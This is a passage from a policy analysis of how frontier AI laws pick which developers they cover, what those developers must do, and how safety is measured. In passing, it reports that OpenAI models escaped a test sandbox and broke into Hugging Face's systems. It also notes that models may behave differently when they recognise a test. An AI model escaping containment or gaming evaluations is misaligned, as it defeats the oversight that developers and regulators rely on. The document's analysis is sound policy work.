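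If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It would drop below Anthropic's and the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 15 months. A company that stayed just under 10²⁶ operations for two years would end up with a model that would have needed about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start.

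The sixfold figure is an average, and a small company may not know the methods behind it. But the conclusion holds even at a much lower rate. If the computing needed fell only threefold a year, it would still fall by a factor of nine in two years, to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. This count includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a clarification from an Anthropic colleague cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

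Under a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, none of those models counts as a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic would probably still qualify as a frontier developer, because it needs only one model above the threshold and Kaplan said "most", not all. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guessed that Claude Fable, Mythos and probably Opus 5.5 exceed the threshold, but that several earlier Opus models do not.

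The Act would not cover every model a company makes just because it covers the company. A developer's safety framework would have to apply to "each frontier model", and most of the incidents it would have to report also concern frontier models. Anthropic could therefore need a framework for Fable but not for a cheaper model released the same month, even if the cheaper model were better at hacking.

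If one commenter's arithmetic is right, a model as capable as Fable 5, which the government forced off the market in June, could soon fall outside the Act. The commenter, Nesov, guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then cut the requirement to a third. If so, a developer using those methods could build an equally capable model with about 10²⁶ operations now, and with far fewer next year.

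Kaplan also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high. This weakens one of the main arguments for compute thresholds, that outsiders can verify them, especially since Anthropic is among the most closely watched AI companies. A regulator with access to the company's records would make more accurate estimates, but it would have to rely on those records.

### What counts as training

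Even with complete records, the regulator would have to decide which operations to count. Developers once used nearly all their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025, industry observers estimated that later stages such as reinforcement learning used 10 to 20 percent of training compute, and expected that share to grow. The FRONTIER Act counts those stages and any later modification by the developer. A model that starts at 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then gets two updates of 1.5 × 10²⁵ each would exceed the threshold with the second update, possibly months after its release.

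Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several other questions that the Act doesn't settle. Developers often train a new model on text that an older one generated, and the Act doesn't specify whether the computing used to produce that text counts, or whether a failed run counts twice when the developer restarts it from an earlier point. If an AI system covered by the Act discovers a more efficient design, a new model that uses the design might need too little computing to be covered. A regulator could answer each of these questions, but companies would have an incentive to arrange their training around the answers, and different states might answer them differently.

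A training-compute threshold also leaves out the computing power used after training. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, gave better answers when it had more computing time per question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A developer can also run hundreds of small models together on one task, and no single model's training compute would show what the group can do.

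### A threshold that can only rise

The Under Secretary of Commerce could not correct the problem, because section 3(f) of the July bill only lets the thresholds rise. Reviews, held at least every two years, would be limited to whether an increase is warranted. At Ho and colleagues' rate, the computing needed for a given ability would have fallen 36-fold by the first review, but the Under Secretary could only leave the thresholds where they were or raise them, which would make the problem worse.

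This limit conflicts with the instruction in the same subsection that the Under Secretary consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the Under Secretary is not allowed to do.

Congress has a reason to restrict the power to adjust thresholds, because an agency that can lower its own thresholds can extend its authority to thousands of small companies that had no part in negotiating the law. Allowing only increases also suits the dollar amounts, since inflation and rising AI budgets will push more companies over them each year. Compute is different because better chips are a reason to raise the threshold, while better training methods are a reason to lower it. Congress could let the Under Secretary lower the compute threshold to a minimum fixed in the statute, while keeping the size tests to protect small companies.

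Other systems are less rigid. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Anthropic suggests that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, and that a capability threshold may eventually make more sense than one based on compute. SB 53 originally let California's Attorney General adjust who was covered, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The state's technology department can recommend a lower threshold in its first report, due by January 1, 2027.

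### When a legal proxy stops working

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI named the general difficulty the "governance misspecification problem" in 2024. Legislators often cannot write their real purpose into a rule, because nobody could apply a law against "dangerous models" consistently. So they use a measurable proxy, such as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The rule is misspecified if the proxy doesn't match the purpose, either because the drafters chose badly or because the technology changed afterwards.

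In 1992, for example, record companies feared digital tape recorders, which could make perfect copies of copies. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which made manufacturers pay royalties on digital audio recorders and build in a system that blocked second-generation copies. The Act's definitions reflected the devices of the day. It covered only devices that copied from a "digital musical recording", meaning an object that contained essentially only sound, such as a compact disc.

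Digital tape never became popular with consumers. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia began selling the Rio, a portable player for MP3 files, and the record industry sued. A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond the next year because the Rio copied music from a computer's hard drive, which was not a "digital musical recording" since it also held programs and documents. Copying spread through computers and MP3 files, while the Act's controls applied to machines that few people bought. Without meaning to evade the law, engineers had found a different way to do what Congress was worried about, as AI developers do when they train a strong model with less computing.

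Companies can also exploit a proxy deliberately, and rapid progress makes this easier. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations but wants to avoid the FRONTIER Act. If training efficiency improves sixfold each year, the developer could wait less than five months and get the same ability from 10²⁶ operations.

A law can cover the right company but use a bad proxy to decide which incidents it must report. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. California's SB 53 covers OpenAI, but KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the company did not have to tell the state, because the reporting duty required death, injury or catastrophic harm and excluded the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. The Institute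 for Law & AI thought it was "far from clear" whether the California, New York and Illinois laws required a report. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt.

### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI companies as organisations, much as the government regulates banks. Dean Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a law professor who also worked on the tort-law paper with van der Merwe. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. In their view, it makes sense to regulate each drug because drugs are developed slowly and change little once they are on the market. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure in its internal controls can make a safe product risky overnight.

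Some risks depend on the developer as a whole rather than on any one model. A foreign government might steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. A developer might also own two models that could be more dangerous together than either is alone, such as one that can carry out long tasks but knows little about pathogens and a weaker one that knows a great deal about them. A law that covered only models above a compute threshold could miss all of these risks.

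Regulating the company also avoids arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain, combine and add tools to their models, so a duty to report on every "new" one invites disputes over small changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running, and between reports on any decision likely to add a large capability or a serious risk. This approach would automatically cover Anthropic's more efficient models. Kaplan's disclosure came 17 months after the paper and considerably strengthens its argument.

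A law can also use compute to select companies and then regulate everything those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this a sensible intermediate step. The FRONTIER Act only partly takes this approach, because it selects companies by compute and size but applies the framework only to their frontier models. A small amendment would fix much of the problem by requiring large developers' frameworks to cover every model that could pose a catastrophic risk. A developer with no model above the compute threshold would still be exempt.

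Companies might try to escape a spending threshold by dividing their work among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for common control, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few companies at the frontier. To prevent such evasion, the FRONTIER Act combines a developer's revenue and spending with those of its affiliates. But its definition of "affiliate" mentions only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court would probably read the definition more broadly, but adding "directly or" would remove the doubt.

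### Small developers and open-weight models

The most serious objection to regulating by size is that dangerous abilities may not stay with large companies. If the computing needed for an ability falls sixfold a year, so does much of its cost. An ability that first required a $500 million training run would require one costing about $14 million two years later, even if chip prices did not fall. A company able to pay that could be far below every size threshold in the table. Lowering the compute threshold would not bring such a company under the law if the law kept its size test.

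Open-weight models make it harder to decide who should be covered. A large company that publishes a model's weights can be subject to the same duties as any other large company, and the FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment. Once the weights are public, anyone with suitable computers can run the model or train it further, including to remove its safeguards. The bill's rule for counting compute could be read to include the original training run when someone else modifies the model, which would make the modifier a frontier developer too. The size tests would still exempt nearly everyone who modified a model.

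Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. If only a manageable number of smaller companies could build them, a second set of rules with a lower threshold might work. If anyone could build them, governments might consider restricting who may possess or use them, but this would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. They favour investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly by using frontier models. The second half of Anthropic's framework likewise covers measures that make a biological or cyber attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the capability comes from.

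The largest developers would still need supervision in that world because they would usually reach new abilities first. Rules for them could give governments time to prepare before others reached the same abilities. At sixfold yearly gains, a company with a hundredth of the leader's computing power would match the leader's present models in about two and a half years, provided it learned the same methods.

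## Choosing what the standard requires

Once drafters have decided which developers a standard covers, they have to decide what those developers must do. They can require a specific measure (a prescriptive requirement), require a result and leave the means open (a performance requirement), or require each developer to write, follow and document its own plan (a management-based requirement). The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on plans, in the form of safety frameworks. For the very largest developers, it also has a test of acceptable risk mitigation, which is a loosely worded performance requirement.

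The differences are easier to see in a single duty, such as preventing the theft of model weights. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, can train away its safeguards, and can go on running it after the developer has withdrawn it from everyone else. A legislature could write the duty in any of these ways:

- Prescriptive: "A developer shall encrypt stored weights, require two employees to approve every copy, and let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave any cluster of computers that holds them."
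- Performance: "A developer shall keep its weights secure against ten experienced hackers who have several months and $1 million."
- Management-based: "A developer shall write, publish and follow a plan for protecting its weights from theft, and review the plan every year."

The attacker in the performance version comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues that sorts attackers into five grades, from amateurs to the most capable states.

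### Naming the measure

An agency needs to know a lot to write the prescriptive version, because it must be confident that these measures work and that every developer can adopt them. Violations are then easy to prove, because an inspector can check the encryption settings and traffic logs without having to establish whether the weights were safe.

The drawback is that the measures go out of date. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. Under a limit of 10 gigabytes a day per cluster, a thief would need 100 days to copy them out of one cluster, which gives the developer a good chance of noticing. If engineers then learn to compress the weights to a quarter of their size, the thief needs 25 days. If the developer also starts keeping copies on ten clusters, the thief can take part of the weights from each and finish in two and a half days, even though the developer has obeyed the limit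 throughout.

An outdated measure can do harm. In 2003, NIST guidance recommended that people use complicated passwords and change them regularly, and many organisations made this compulsory. In response, employees chose predictable variations on the same word, and NIST dropped the advice in 2017.

A developer can follow a security standard to the letter and still leave its model's weights vulnerable to theft. It might encrypt the stored weights but leave them unprotected in the memory of the computers that run the model, or have two employees approve each copy without asking what the copy is for.

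China has a simple security requirement of this kind in its national specification for generative AI, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Companies must separate the systems they use to train a model from the systems that run it for customers. Separate servers meet the requirement, as do separate virtual networks on shared hardware. An assessor can check this in an afternoon, but the result is weak evidence of whether a skilled attacker could get from one side to the other.

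### Naming the result

With a performance requirement, the agency has to decide which attackers a developer must be able to withstand and how to find out whether it could, but it doesn't have to know how to protect weights. A theft would be good evidence that a developer had fallen short of the requirement, but it would come too late, and a careful thief might never be noticed. So the agency would have to hire its own hackers to test developers' defenses.

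Even then, a pass is weaker evidence than it seems. If a developer's defences would fail against one attack in ten, they would still withstand a single test attack 90% of the time and five independent ones 59% of the time. The agency would need 22 test attacks, at up to $1 million each, to have a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. The largest developers could easily pay for that, but 22 attacks that each take months are hard to fit in before a release.

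A performance requirement can keep the same wording as methods of attack change, because the developer has to update its defences to keep meeting it. But a duty to withstand ten hackers with $1 million would become stricter every year without anyone having decided that it should, because capable AI agents make those hackers much more dangerous.

A company can meet the duty on paper only, by preparing for the test instead of the danger. US regulators revealed in 2015 that Volkswagen had done this with diesel cars, using software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. A developer that knew when the test attack was coming could tighten access for those months and relax it afterwards.

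Performance requirements can fail without any cheating when the result takes years to show. In 1991, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that specified results, such as keeping water out. Builders adopted new claddings and untreated timber, inspectors had no good way to judge how well these would last, and tens of thousands of homes leaked and rotted. The accounting firm PwC estimated the cost in 2009 at about NZ$11 billion.

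### China's pass rates

The Chinese specification also contains the most detailed numerical tests that any government has set for AI models. The current version, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. It grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a February 2024 technical document by the committee TC260. The "T" in "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, so it is not a law, but companies have a strong reason to meet it because officials use it when they register chatbots and other services that could influence public opinion.

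Assessors build banks of test questions and draw random samples from them:

| Test | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 for people to check and 1,000 for software | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

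The last test stops a company from passing the others with a model that refuses almost everything. The main bank covers 31 types of risk, with at least 50 questions on each of 17 political and discriminatory types and at least 20 on each of the rest. Assessors must update all three banks at least monthly. The pass rates were already in the 2024 document, so they have changed less than the questions.

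These rates are averages over a whole bank, so a model can fail completely on one type of risk and still pass. A bank of 2,000 questions might include only 50 about promoting terrorism. A model that answered all of those badly and everything else well would score 97.5%. The refusal bank might hold only 20 such questions in 500, so the same model would probably pass that test too. An average may be tolerable for insulting remarks, because the harm depends roughly on how many there are. But it is the wrong measure for instructions on making a pathogen, because one accurate answer could be enough to cause serious harm.

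None of the 31 types specifically covers help with biological weapons or losing control of a model, although a broad heading such as endangering national security might include them. The State Administration for Market Regulation also suggests that companies use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. This should make the model safer, but if those questions resemble the ones in the assessment, a high score partly reflects practice. Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who worked on the English translation, thought it unclear how far China could enforce the stricter measures while its companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

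### Plans that the developer writes

A management-based requirement demands the least expertise from the agency, which only has to know what subjects a good plan should cover. The agency proves a breach by comparing the developer's conduct with the commitments in its plan. The developer can revise the plan at any time, so the plan can keep up with technology, but revisions can also weaken it.

California's SB 53 works like this. Under the text in a database of AI laws, AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects:

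- using technical standards and accepted industry practices
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- reducing the risks that its assessments find
- reviewing those assessments before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company
- using outside assessors
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
- responding to safety incidents
- making sure its own staff carry out the framework
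- managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models

The framework must cover cybersecurity practices that protect model weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". The law lets the developer choose how strong an attacker to guard against, so a company that planned only for amateurs would comply as long as it followed its plan.

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework, which tempts developers to make their frameworks vaguer. Suppose one company promises to test its defences every three months, and another promises "appropriate" security. If neither runs any tests, only the first has clearly broken the law. The law limits this temptation a little by prohibiting materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and because the frameworks are published, customers and journalists can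 compare them.

Developers can also weaken their promises openly. In May 2025, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic revised its safety policy so that the security level it was about to adopt for Claude Opus 4 no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with privileged access. If SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic could have made the same change by publishing the new text with a justification within 30 days. The public would have learned the company's reasons, but no official could have rejected the change.

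New York and Illinois copied the ten subjects with small changes. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one. A court might therefore reject a two-sentence section on security in New York and accept it in California. New York also requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million each. New York's oversight office can add reporting duties by rule, but the act does not expressly let it set a minimum level of security. The New York duties start on January 1, 2027.

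The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed one chamber kept California's word "approaches" and added the yearly independent audit, which will begin in 2028 according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are, but does not have to judge whether a framework that covers all ten subjects would keep anyone safe. Developers seem comfortable with this approach. OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared model as the basis for a national one, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

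### The EU's more detailed process

The EU also makes developers manage their own risks, but it specifies the process in much more detail. The AI Act requires companies whose models pose systemic risk to evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity. The Code of Practice of July 2025 explains how to do this, and its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) contains ten commitments.

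A company that signs the Code first writes a framework that includes its criteria for acceptable risk. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, which must include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It analyses them, partly by testing the model, and compares the results with its criteria. If the risk is too high, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the company must send a report on this process to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market. The company must also report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

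For model weights, the Code combines all three kinds of requirement. The company sets a security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop, who must include both outsiders and insiders. It then adopts a list of measures, such as encrypting stored weights and keeping a register of every device that holds them. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The duty does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

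The *Safety and Security Chapter* calls for companies to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. This avoids tying the Code to the methods of 2025. But a handful of developers largely determine the state of the art, so if all of them neglect something, the principle does little to correct it.

The Code is voluntary, and the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* that it creates no binding obligations beyond those already in the Act. The Commission and the member states have accepted it as adequate for showing compliance. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* says companies that sign and follow it get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Meta refused,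 objecting to "legal uncertainties" and to measures it said went far beyond the Act, as ITPro reported in *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to obey the Act, so it must persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. The AI Office can also find a company's precautions inadequate, because the Act requires companies to reduce their risks, not just follow their own plans.

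### When plans work

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the standard theory of when to rely on companies' plans in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They asked whether the government can measure the result it cares about, and whether the companies resemble one another. If it can measure the result, it should usually set a performance requirement. If it cannot, but the companies are alike, it can prescribe the same technology for all of them. Management-based regulation is suitable when results are hard to measure and companies differ too much for a single rule to fit them all. Their examples were food safety, chemical accidents and toxic pollution.

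Frontier AI clearly meets the condition about measurement, because catastrophes are rare and safety tests are still poor. It is less clear that developers differ enough, because there are only a few, they buy similar chips, and the same foreign intelligence services want to steal from all of them. This similarity favours prescribing at least some security measures. Methods for keeping a model under control vary more between companies and change from year to year, so the argument for requiring plans is stronger there.

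Evidence from other industries is moderately encouraging. In the 1990s, 14 US states made factories plan how to reduce their use or release of toxic chemicals, mostly without making them carry out the plans. Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in these states with similar ones elsewhere and found that the planning laws cut toxic releases by nearly 30%, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) studied a federal rule that made juice producers identify and monitor the points where contamination could occur. They estimated that it prevented around 500 illnesses a year.

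Both studies concern harms that happen often enough to measure. A factory manager who plans carefully sees the savings on chemicals within a year or two, and an inspector can check whether pollution has fallen. Nobody gets that feedback on a plan for an event that has never happened, so the plan can be very bad without anyone noticing. BP's official 2009 plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico listed walruses among the local wildlife and named a scientist who had died in 2005 as an expert contact. The US government had approved the plan before the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010.

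That plan was bad as written, regardless of whether BP followed it. An agency that had read it critically would have caught the error about walruses. For SB 53 to avoid the same problem, someone outside the company needs the expertise to recognise a bad plan and the power to send it back.

### Starting with principles

Jonas Schuett, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), address how precise the requirements should be. A principle might require AI systems to be safe and secure, while a specific rule might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular published protocol. Like Kaplow, they think specific rules are easier to obey and enforce. But such rules can encourage box-ticking, and principles adapt better when the regulator does not yet know which behaviour would serve its purpose.

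They recommend starting with binding principles, having regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently building up the regulators' expertise. Requirements should become more specific as people learn what works. For example, a legislature might at first require developers to protect their model weights adequately. After two years of inspections, the regulator might have learned that two-person approval stops most insiders and costs little, and could then require it.

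This is compatible with Kaplow's doubts about leaving the law vague, because the regulator would do the research needed to write rules. It also assumes, as Schuett and colleagues state, that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that many safety practices are immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them. These assumptions hold less well for preventing the theft of model weights than for preventing a model from deceiving its developer, because decades of experience in computer security apply to theft.

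Legislators are more likely to omit close supervision than any other part of the proposal, because it costs money. Britain's Financial Services Authority relied heavily on principles before the 2008 banking crisis and supervised some banks lightly. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that the approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, still recommend a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI in the UK, but they want a dedicated body to supervise. California has adopted this flexibility but has not given any agency the job of judging whether developers' precautions are good enough.

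### Safety cases

A regulator can also require the developer to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The regulator then checks the argument for flaws.

The main claim might be that a criminal group is very unlikely to steal the model weights in the coming year. The developer would break this into smaller claims: that it knows where every copy is, that no employee can remove one alone, and that an alarm would sound before much data had left. Each needs its own evidence, such as an inventory, a record of who has access, and the results of test attacks. A reviewer might then ask whether the inventory includes the copies that researchers make for experiments. If it doesn't, the first claim fails, and so does the main one.

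In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues describe the arguments a developer could make about the model itself. The simplest is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. As models improve, this stops being true, and the developer has to argue that its controls would prevent the harm, or that the model can be trusted not to attempt it. The evidence for trustworthiness is the weakest, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Before the regulator can accept or reject any of these arguments, it has to decide separately how unlikely a catastrophe must be.

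A safety case requires more of the agency than SB 53 does, because officials must understand the argument well enough to challenge it. They can reject an unconvincing case without proving that the model is dangerous, which matters when proof would require a disaster. Officials can also see when the argument is out of date. If it assumes that the model cannot write a working cyberattack and a new test shows that the model can, the developer has to make a different case or stop.

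Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can become paperwork, as happened with Britain's Nimrod surveillance planes. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the contractors had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. The people involved had assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as a way to confirm this.

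AI developers face a similar temptation, since the staff who write a safety case usually want the company to release the model. A regulator can counter it by having independent experts write the strongest case against release. The EU Code already requires something close to a safety case, because the company's report to the AI Office must justify accepting the remaining risks and state the conditions that would invalidate that justification.

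### Who should write the substance

The main political dispute is over how much of this to leave to developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom had asked for advice, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would contribute their expertise and publish information about their systems, and outsiders would check their claims. The experts based this partly on the history of consumer products and the energy industry. They did not endorse any particular bill, but SB 53 followed their approach closely.

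In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the division of labour. They argue that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts early may lock in ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed. Letting developers design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them produces information that later laws can draw on. They call SB 53 a first step and want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Some of the people behind the approach have since joined developers, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the first report and write the second and now works at Anthropic.

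ARI, the advocacy group that objected to the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause, thinks this gives developers too much power. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to address the risks adequately. This is a fair description of the three state laws, but it goes too far as a general claim, because the EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and the FRONTIER Act would require acceptable mitigation from the largest developers. ARI adds that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Besides Anthropic's change on insiders, OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

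On September 16, 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding standards set by "the government, not AI companies". They cited that summer's incidents, in which AI models escaped human oversight, and several whistleblowers' accounts. They argued that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow.

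Under ARI's detailed plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, developers would still write their own frameworks, but each framework would have to cover five areas: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each risk, the developer would explain how it tests, why the tests are sufficient, and what result would make it act. A federal regulator would set and regularly revise minimum requirements for the frameworks, using developers' published commitments, CAISI's analysis and independent research. Companies would contribute to these requirements but not write them, because "input is different from authorship". The five areas do not include the theft of model weights, although even SB 53 covers it.

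The two sides therefore agree that developers should draft the plans and outsiders should check them, but they disagree about whether an official should be allowed to reject a plan for being too weak. Carnegie's worry about locking in bad policy applies mainly to prescriptive requirements. A minimum standard that specifies which attackers a developer must withstand would leave the developer free to choose and change its defences.

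A better objection is that ARI's minimum would discourage some companies from making ambitious commitments. The regulator would draw on what developers already promise and could never let the level of protection fall, so a company that published an ambitious commitment might find it compulsory for the whole industry two years later. Some companies would welcome this, since it would bind their competitors. ARI partly addresses this disincentive by letting the regulator demand more than the industry currently does, so that keeping quiet would not guarantee a low minimum. The rule against lowering protection also depends on being able to measure protection. Otherwise officials could not tell whether dropping an obsolete measure, such as the old password advice, made anyone less safe.

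A standard that companies help draft can be strict or lax, depending largely on who can reject a weak draft. Alibaba, Huawei's cloud business and DeepSeek helped draft China's specification, and it still contains numerical requirements that a company can fail to meet.

A legislature can answer differently for different duties. Governments have spent decades defending secrets against foreign spies and know more than most developers about how those spies work, so they are well placed to set a minimum for protecting model weights. They have no comparable experience of keeping a highly capable model under control, so a safety case that a skilled regulator can reject would suit that duty better than a detailed rule. The July text of the FRONTIER Act does not make clear whether the Under Secretary's "minimum requirements" could set a level of security or only require developers to address the topic.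 Congress could settle this by stating in the bill that the Under Secretary may specify which attackers developers must protect their weights against.

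## Setting the level of safety and measuring it

Congress could set a minimum for protecting model weights by specifying the kind of attacker the protections must stop. Specifying how safe the model itself must be is harder. A law can cap the probability of a given harm, name a capability that triggers set safeguards, or require a model's benefits to outweigh its risks. Each approach relies on measurements, which are often poor for frontier models.

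### A maximum probability of harm

The clearest target is a number, such as a yearly chance of no more than 1 in 10,000 that a model contributes to 50 deaths. Nuclear regulators use targets like this. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident. That increase is too small to observe directly, so the Commission also uses targets for events whose frequency engineers can estimate for a single reactor. Serious damage to the core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large early release of radiation less than once in 100,000.

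Aviation authorities based their safety target on the accident record. Airliners once had a serious accident about every million flying hours, and failures of the aircraft's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one every 10 million hours. The authorities assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided this rate equally among them, so each could happen no more than once in a billion hours. Manufacturers show that they meet this limit by combining the failure rates of separate parts. For example, if two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

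This method needs a record of past accidents, measured failure rates, and good reason to think the backups won't all fail together. Frontier AI has none of these. An assessor could still estimate the risk by multiplying estimates for each step that leads to a catastrophe. Suppose ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, half of them use a particular model, its safeguards fail against 2% of those, and its help raises a group's chance of success from 1% to 5%. The model then adds 10 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.04 = 0.004 attacks a year, 40 times the target of 1 in 10,000. But if the number of groups and the safeguards' failure rate could each be ten times higher or lower, the result could be anywhere from 0.00004 to 0.4 attacks a year.

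More testing would narrow only some of these ranges. To show with 95% confidence that something fails less than once in N trials, a tester needs about 3N trials without a failure. For the aviation target, that means three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Aviation authorities therefore require stricter development procedures for software whose failure would be more serious, rather than asking manufacturers to prove a failure rate. So even the industry with the best-known numerical target doesn't apply it to software, the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

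A risk calculation can also leave out what goes wrong. Boeing assumed that pilots would react within seconds if the 737 MAX's flight-control software wrongly pushed the nose down, so it did not rate that failure as catastrophic. The failure contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Risk estimates for AI depend even more on how people will behave, including people trying to cause harm.

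A numerical risk limit can still help the people writing the rules. If five developers each stayed just within a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000, together they would have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, or nearly 5% over a century. A legislature that found this too high would know it needed a stricter limit for each company. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that developers use probability targets indirectly, to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions about particular models, because risk estimates are so unreliable.

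### Capabilities that trigger safeguards

Most developers' safety frameworks already work this way. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers set up, the frameworks specify in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and use a biological weapon. To test for it, a developer might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

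The assessor then doesn't have to guess how many terrorists there are. But somebody still has to decide which safeguards are "sufficient", and therefore how much risk is acceptable. A safeguard that stops 99% of dangerous requests might be adequate if few people try to get around it but too weak if thousands do.

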